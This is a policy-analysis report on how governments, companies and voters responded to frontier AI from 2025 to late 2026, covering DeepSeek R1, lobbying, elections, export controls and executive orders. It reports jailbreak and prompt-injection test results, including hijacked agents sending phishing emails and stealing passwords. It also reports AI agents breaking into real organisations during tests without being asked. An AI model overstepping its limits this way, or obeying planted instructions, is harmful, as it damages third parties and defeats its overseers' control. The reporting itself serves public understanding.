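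The cost figure had been available to investors for a month when DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store in late January. As with ChatGPT in 2022, people reacted when the technology became visible to outsiders. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology shares, argued that launching a competitive chatbot was far easier than building the infrastructure of America's largest companies, and recommended buying.

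Neither of them was talking about dangerous AI, nor was President Trump when he called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" that same day.

### What governments did in the following year

| Stated purpose | Main examples | Danger named | New safety duty for US developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect government devices | Bans in Texas (31 January), Australia (4 February) and New York (10 February) | Spying and data theft | None |
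| Protect personal data | Italy's order (30 January); South Korea's suspension of downloads (February) | Unlawful handling of users' data | None |
| Limit China's access to chips | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip (April) | Chinese supercomputers | None |
| Build more AI at home | The EU's InvestAI plan (February) | Falling behind | None |
| Avoid or remove safety rules | Company submissions (March); proposed moratorium on state laws (May) | Falling behind | None; the moratorium would have blocked state duties |

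The device bans came fastest. They restricted what officials could install, but the public could still use the app. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said he would not let the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure" through apps that harvest data. The Australian government found "an unacceptable level of security risk".

Italy went further and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Its data protection authority had asked the company what it did with the data, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this reply "completely insufficient". On the 0 to 5 scale, the order rates a 5 in Italy if stopping a service counts as blocking a model. The order was narrow, since Italians could still download R1 and run it on their own machines, which sends no data to China.

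In April 2025, a committee of the House of Representatives called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and recommended tighter export controls on chips. The same month, the administration began to require a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter. But the administration agreed in July to let sales resume, and in December Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200. The H20 restriction had lasted about three months, much less than Biden's order on AI safety, even though it was aimed at China.

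R1's influence on spending is harder to identify. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, one day after R1's release, so they must have prepared it earlier. In February the European Commission presented InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the AI race was "far from over". Europeans had been worrying about their competitiveness for months, so R1 may only have helped her argue for the plan.

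Opponents of domestic rules used the same language. In Paris that February, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In March, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security, and cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. In May, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many such statements.

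### What safety tests found

R1 had the kind of safety problems that had worried governments at Bletchley. Within two weeks of its release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that it had refused none of 50 harmful requests. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model did almost as badly, so the weakness was not specific to Chinese models. In its revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that further training by outsiders could remove its protections. The company rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

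The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the results for DeepSeek's most secure model included:

- With a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
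- When it worked as an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from its task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

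The gaps on jailbreaks and hijacking are large enough to take seriously, even though the center had reason to favour American products. The action plan had required it to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A rule requiring every widely released model to resist jailbreaks would have addressed the danger more directly, but it would also have applied to American companies.

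NIST announced no restriction when it published the results. The most plausible later response is a provision in the December 2025 defence authorisation law that requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Members of Congress had been proposing such bans since February, so the evaluation may have added support for them but did not prompt the first proposals.

### How a rival's progress can weaken protection

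The reaction to R1 suggests how a capability jump could make governments less cautious. Suppose a testing requirement would delay every American release by three months. It would cut a 12-month lead over China to nine months, or a four-month lead to one month. The rule reduces the risk by the same amount in both cases, but its drawback looks much greater in the second.

A rival's advance may raise the signal of danger, S, in the response function while lowering political receptiveness, P. In an illustrative case where S rises from 1 to 1.2 and P falls from 0.5 to 0.3, their product falls from 0.50 to 0.36. If sensitivity and persistence are unchanged, a response that would have levelled off at 2 on the scale levels off at about 1.4 instead. A forecaster therefore needs to know who made the advance as well as how large it was.

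Comparing o1 with R1 gives some support for this. The two models had similar abilities, and the full version of o1 came out about six weeks before R1, but only R1, the Chinese model, led to bans, hearings and comparisons to Sputnik. R1 was also free, open and apparently cheap, so its nationality can't explain the whole difference.

The example also assumes that a delay in America would not affect China's progress, which is doubtful if Chinese models learn from American ones. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Holding back an American model might therefore slow its Chinese competitors too.

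### Abiri's criticism

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea of giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning the race adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

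Abiri argues at length against the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On the knowledge test MMLU, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through published papers, open models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. If a lead disappears within months, Abiri argues, governments are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

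These numbers probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. MMLU scores had little room left to rise by then, so the gap would have narrowed even if American models were still pulling ahead on harder tasks. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model did in software and hacking, the abilities that alarmed governments in 2026.

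On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The record supports this for disclosure laws such as SB 53, which mostly requires what leading developers already did, but less so for mandatory tests or pauses, which could delay a release by months. On the third, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, biological weapons easier to make later, and very advanced AI harder to control in the long run. He uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" because every country would be exposed to these dangers, including the one that won the race.

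### The case for competing

A defender of the competitive view can accept that leads are short and still think they matter. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months at the right moment could be decisive. Abiri himself accepts that the trade might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive security benefits. An American slowdown could also make the most advanced AI less safe if it let DeepSeek take the lead, because DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of American frontier models. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

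This reasoning doesn't require weak rules at home. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* discusses an essay in which Amodei responded to R1 by defending limits on chip sales, which slow a competitor without loosening anyone's safety duties. A larger lead could even make it easier to be cautious, and Anthropic promises in its current framework to delay dangerous models when it is clearly ahead. Forecasters should therefore distinguish between competition that leads to export controls and competition that leads to deregulation.

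Analysts disagreed about whether export controls work. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be accelerating China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that America needed smarter controls. R1 can't settle the question. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which has the same computing power as the restricted H100 but moves data between chips more slowly, so R1 is a poor test of tighter limits. DeepSeek's chief executive did say that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

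### Whether R1 changed American policy

R1 appeared too late to have caused the American repeal, and Trump's replacement order came four days before the market crash. The argument behind both, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, was already in use in 2023. At a Senate hearing that year, a technology trade group warned that too much regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". In June, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead". Even Biden, in his farewell address five days before R1's release, called for safeguards but also demanded that America, not China, lead in AI.

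R1 therefore seems mainly to have given the administration a justification for a change it had already made. Politicians who opposed safety rules could now point to a Chinese product and a record stock market loss, but it is hard to find a safety rule that was dropped as a result. Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate rejected it less than six months after R1 appeared, and California and New York enacted their frontier laws later that year. R1's clearest effects on policy were the device bans and data-protection orders, which governments had no reason to write before the app became popular.

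## Industry lobbying, campaign money and the 2026 elections

OpenAI and Google lobbied the White House against state AI laws in March 2025. Five months later, technology investors and executives set up a fund to elect politicians who agreed with them. Money may have contributed to the policy retreat, alongside economic competition and changes of government. Companies helped weaken particular laws, but the new AI funds came too late to have started the retreat.

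### Lobbying since 2022

Organisations that lobby the US government about specific laws or rules must file reports on it every quarter. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, searches these reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", as *AI Lobby Expands* explains. The table shows OpenSecrets' counts alongside companies' federal lobbying expenses on all subjects.

| Period | Organisations lobbying on AI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
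|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | None | None | At least $8M |
| 2023 | 451 | $0.38M | At least $0.05M in the third quarter | Over $10M |
| 2024 | 648 | Perhaps $1.8M | – | At least $8M |
| 2025 | 774 | Over $1.1M in the first half | Over $1.1M in the first half | $10.1M |
| January to June 2026 | – | $2.22M | $3.53M | At least $4M |
| July to September 2026 | – | $1.53M | $2.11M | At least $2M |

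The first two counts come from Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024), the third from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and the fourth from Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Microsoft's minimums are based on a report in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) that the company has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

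OpenAI's lobbying figures for 2024 and 2025 are uncertain. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) gives $1.8 million for the first half of 2025, but Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending almost doubled to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. These can't both be right, and the $1.8 million may be the total for 2024.

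The number of organisations lobbying on AI rose by 185% in 2023, 44% in 2024 and 19% in 2025. Lobbying therefore grew fastest while governments were adopting their first measures on frontier AI, and more slowly during the retreat. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of individual AI lobbyists was also flat from 2020 to 2022, then climbed to more than 3,500 in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

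Many of these organisations have no stake in frontier models. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) found Coca-Cola, Nike and several sports leagues among those that mentioned AI. The count also includes civil rights groups that want stricter rules and have far smaller budgets than Microsoft.

Spending is also a poor measure of opposition to regulation. Anthropic spent $5.64 million in the first nine months of 2026, 50% more than OpenAI, yet it has generally asked for more regulation than its competitors have. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that the subject listed in a filing doesn't show which side the company took or whether any decision changed.

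### The political committees

Campaign money is easier to assign to a side. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Network | Main backers | Money | Aim | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $125M raised by its own account; at least $54M spent | Light federal rules that override state laws | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
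| Meta's four committees | Meta | $65M given; $25M refunded | State politicians friendly to AI | No overall tally |
| Public First | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety | Over $63M spent | Stricter rules | 10 of 17 candidates won |

The spending and results for the first and third networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its $125 million is also hard to verify. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million.

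Meta concentrated on state politics, where companies were facing new AI laws and the same money can have more influence. Freeman (2026) reports in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* that Meta put $45 million into a committee that could operate in several states and $20 million into one for California. It took back $25 million of the total before the elections, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests gave at least 20% of the money outside groups received for California legislative races.

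Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First super PACs, but barred it from using the money to influence elections (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes the restriction). That makes the company's role less direct than many news reports suggested. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs.

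Anthropic's gift could still have made more election spending possible. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that a non-profit like Public First Action must usually keep political activity below half of its spending. If the group spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

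Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a safely Democratic district in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target, arguing that his bill would help China win the AI race (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its advertisements attacked him for working at the data company Palantir, although Joe Lonsdale, one of the fund's donors, had co-founded the company.

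Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, and super PACs that favour AI safety spent over $19 million for him. He lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons not to attribute his defeat to the attacks. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

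Bores also gained ground during the campaign. His odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an April poll, but within four points or ahead in the polls from May. In February he said some voters had first heard of him through the attacks. Both sides spent heavily, so the race can't show what either side's money achieved.

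Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about warning other politicians. Transformer compares the group's strategy with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. There is little sign that the warning worked. The governor of Illinois signed a stricter law than the RAISE Act a month after Bores lost, and Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026. The campaign also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising, as Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

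### Whether money caused the retreat

The new committees could not have caused the American repeal, because Leading the Future began in August 2025, seven months after it. Technology billionaires donated heavily to Trump's 2024 campaign, and that money may have strengthened his promise to repeal Biden's AI order. But he repealed it as part of a mass cancellation of Biden's orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

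Lobbying and weak regulation could also occur together without one causing the other. Companies may lobby more when they expect stricter rules, which fits the surge of 2023 and the record spending of 2026. Donors may choose politicians who already agree with them, which fits the spending in safe seats. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation, so if the group was trying to change his mind, it failed.

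The evidence of influence is stronger for particular measures. California legislators removed audits from SB 53 and cut its penalties explicitly to answer the bill's opponents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Huang's close relationship with Trump may have mattered more than the spending.

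ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lobbyists and lawmakers also credited the industry with stopping AI bills in Congress. Lobbyists have a reason to say so, and Congress had failed to pass technology laws before. When the industry needed Congress to act and override state AI laws, the Senate refused almost unanimously.

Industry money therefore seems able to soften a bill or help block one, but it is a poor explanation for the retreat as a whole. American campaign money can't explain why Britain never introduced its promised bill, although the same companies could lobby ministers there. Lobbying is best treated in the response function as one influence on receptiveness (P) that affects the details of a measure more than whether a government wants one.

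### When companies asked for rules

Industry executives opposed a draft executive order in May 2026, but by late June some were asking for formal regulation. The government had meanwhile put export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit a release to about 20 approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives considered this improvised system more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. A trade association called for "a formal process". Companies feared that lobbying too hard might provoke further restrictions.

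Companies judge a proposed law against what would happen without it, so unpredictable restrictions made a predictable law more attractive to them. This doesn't mean that they had come to want strict rules. A forecaster should expect industry opposition to weaken when officials are already blocking models by other means.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it circulated in Congress in October 2026, shows what one company wanted from such a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe its main provisions:

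- Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would test frontier models and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk.
- The department could seek a court order against a model only if it posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
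- The law would override some state laws, including SB 53.

The draft would be a 5 on the 0 to 5 scale, like SB 1047. But the government could rarely use its power to block a model, since it would have to show that a disaster was imminent.

Critics said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte with support from both parties. That bill also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order without going to court first. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said Anthropic's draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Calvin's criticism is plausible, because the government had blocked Anthropic's own models in June without meeting such a test. That block also gave Anthropic a commercial interest in the stricter standard of proof. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's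 federal lobbying, replied that the company would change the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. More than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trackers differ on the number of measures. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a tally of 41 measures in ten states, of which the industry won one.

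The exit polls can't show how many votes the issue changed. The 56% combines 23% who answered "crucial" and 33% who answered "major", and voters could give the same answer about several issues. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted Republican.

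The AI committees seem to have noticed the public mood. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election (HR NEWS). One exception was South Carolina, where a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

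### Data centres and catastrophic risk

Voters who opposed data centres complained mainly about electricity prices, local resources and jobs rather than catastrophic risks from AI. A town's ban on a data centre does not require developers to test or secure a model, so it rates 0 on the scale. It could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but companies may build elsewhere.

The two concerns overlap. About two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and people with that view were more likely to oppose data centres. But "harm" could mean unemployment, deepfakes or extinction, and the poll doesn't separate them. A law that makes developers pay for their electricity might satisfy a voter worried about power bills without changing how developers test their models.

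Candidates known for frontier AI regulation provide a more direct test, but there were few of them. Bores lost narrowly. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, but San Francisco is so heavily Democratic that his victory is weak evidence about voters elsewhere. Several winners campaigned on catastrophic risk. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, and Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

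Anger about data centres could still help pass laws on frontier models by making politicians less afraid of the industry. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 31 votes beyond their 259 seats in the House. The states face neither obstacle, and Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in the same elections.

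## US government action after models showed hacking ability in 2026

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing federal duties on AI developers and trying to override state ones. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. The most likely cause of this change is new evidence of what AI models could do to computer systems. An election can explain the repeal of Biden's order but not this change, because Trump was president throughout.

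### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and briefed senior officials on it. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate (the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%), and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a well-defended real one. But an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%.

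A fairly small improvement can produce a result like this. Suppose all 32 steps are independent and equally hard. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 96% would then raise its chance of completing the whole attack from about 3% to about 27%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the example shows how gradual progress can look like a sudden new danger.

*May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that officials worried foreign adversaries could use similar models to find and exploit weaknesses in American systems. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) calls Mythos a major driver of government discussions and mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. People who had never used the models could easily see why hacking ability mattered, unlike the gains of the reasoning models in 2024.

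### The postponed draft

The government first extended an existing programme. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar agreements since 2024. The new agreements were also voluntary.

News of a draft executive order emerged the same week. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before public release, and agencies would create a classified test of advanced abilities. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying he did not want to put America's lead over China at risk.

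Accounts of who persuaded him differ, though they could both be true. Lau and Frame cite a Politico report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among those who opposed the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns.

Trump also faced pressure for more regulation. A group of 62 conservative activists, religious leaders, professors and policymakers asked for mandatory testing and government approval before release. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said "it would be insane" not to give intelligence agencies early access. The dispute therefore didn't split cleanly along party lines.

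### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. Agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
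2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure that need time to fix weaknesses.

The order describes this as a voluntary framework and says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that companies don't have to share any information about their latest models. The order rates a 2 on the 0 to 5 scale, one level below Biden's order, which required developers to report.

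Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter review "the AI industry's latest victory". The order does require federal agencies, within 30 days, to prioritize defending their own systems and to form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury-led clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, about 12 days late.

Trump's order was better designed than Biden's in one respect, because its framework depends on what a model can do rather than on how much computing power a developer used for training, which was the basis of Biden's reporting duty. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government test of dangerous ability a sturdier foundation for reviewing models, and the kind a mandatory system would need. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check it. It also covers only hacking,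 so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would fall outside it.

### The June export controls

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5.

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the reported sequence of events. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5. Officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify cutting off access so broadly. The Commerce Department then imposed the controls.

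Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, so the measure was legally narrower than a ban. But Anthropic said it could not block foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time, so it removed public access for everyone. The controls rate a 5 because the government stopped the distribution of a model against its developer's wishes.

White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, according to WIRED. Security experts said this might be impossible. After two weeks of talks, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for judging how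 serious a jailbreak is. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic broke its commitments.

In under three weeks, the government went from demanding something that perhaps no developer could do to accepting a fix for one flaw. It published too little evidence for outsiders to judge whether the flaw justified the controls. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for the legal basis for the controls, and Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued.

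On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when officials intervened | Already released | About to be released |
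| Company's answer to the request | Refused | Agreed |
| Instrument | Export controls | Informal request |
| Time until the government allowed wide access | 18 days | 12 days |

### De facto licensing

The framework the order called for was ready by early August, almost exactly on time. The White House briefed leading developers on it but did not publish it, and reportedly never will. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and exempts models with downloadable weights, however capable.

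Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. He argues this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He says the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although no single step amounts to licensing. In his view, OpenAI's agreement two weeks after the export controls was voluntary "in name only", because other developers had seen what refusal could lead to.

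Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes Trump on most subjects, but people on both sides share the diagnosis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto preapproval system after both interventions. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI action plan, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in that criticism.

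According to Just Security, a legal analysis site, a mandatory permit scheme would need a statute, and courts would quickly frustrate a scheme without one. That is a reason to doubt that the system would survive a serious legal challenge. But the administration may rarely have to defend a scheme in court if companies comply when asked. A developer that sues could lose weeks of sales even if it eventually wins, and it would still need the government's goodwill for its next model.

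Calling two interventions within a month "licensing" is still an overstatement. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal. Under the unpublished framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered but may not know how officials decided. This also makes the system hard to code. It is formally a 2, but it works more like a 5 if developers believe that refusing will bring another export ban. Which code fits better depends on what a few officials would do.

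### After the break-ins

The second trigger was a series of disclosures that AI models had attacked real organisations during tests, without anyone asking them to. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July.

Members of Congress introduced bills almost at once, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, with voluntary incident reporting. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

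Lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). They would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

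The FRONTIER Act was introduced one week after the disclosure, but it came out of the draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released on 4 June, before both the break-ins and the export controls. The break-ins therefore did not prompt its main provisions, though they could have affected its prospects.

The White House took longer and chose a softer approach. On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. That month he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

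Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the one-page accord's four layers: internal controls on dangerous abilities and unauthorised access, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Six companies signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the meeting without signing.

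The voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 also included outside testing, so the accord's main additions are the permanent auditor and the board committee. These could matter, since an auditor can find problems a company would rather not look for. But the company chooses the auditor and faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. The accord says only that its measures may become law "over time".

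On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the group, now called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) says the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. Clayton promised a report within 120 days, by early 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

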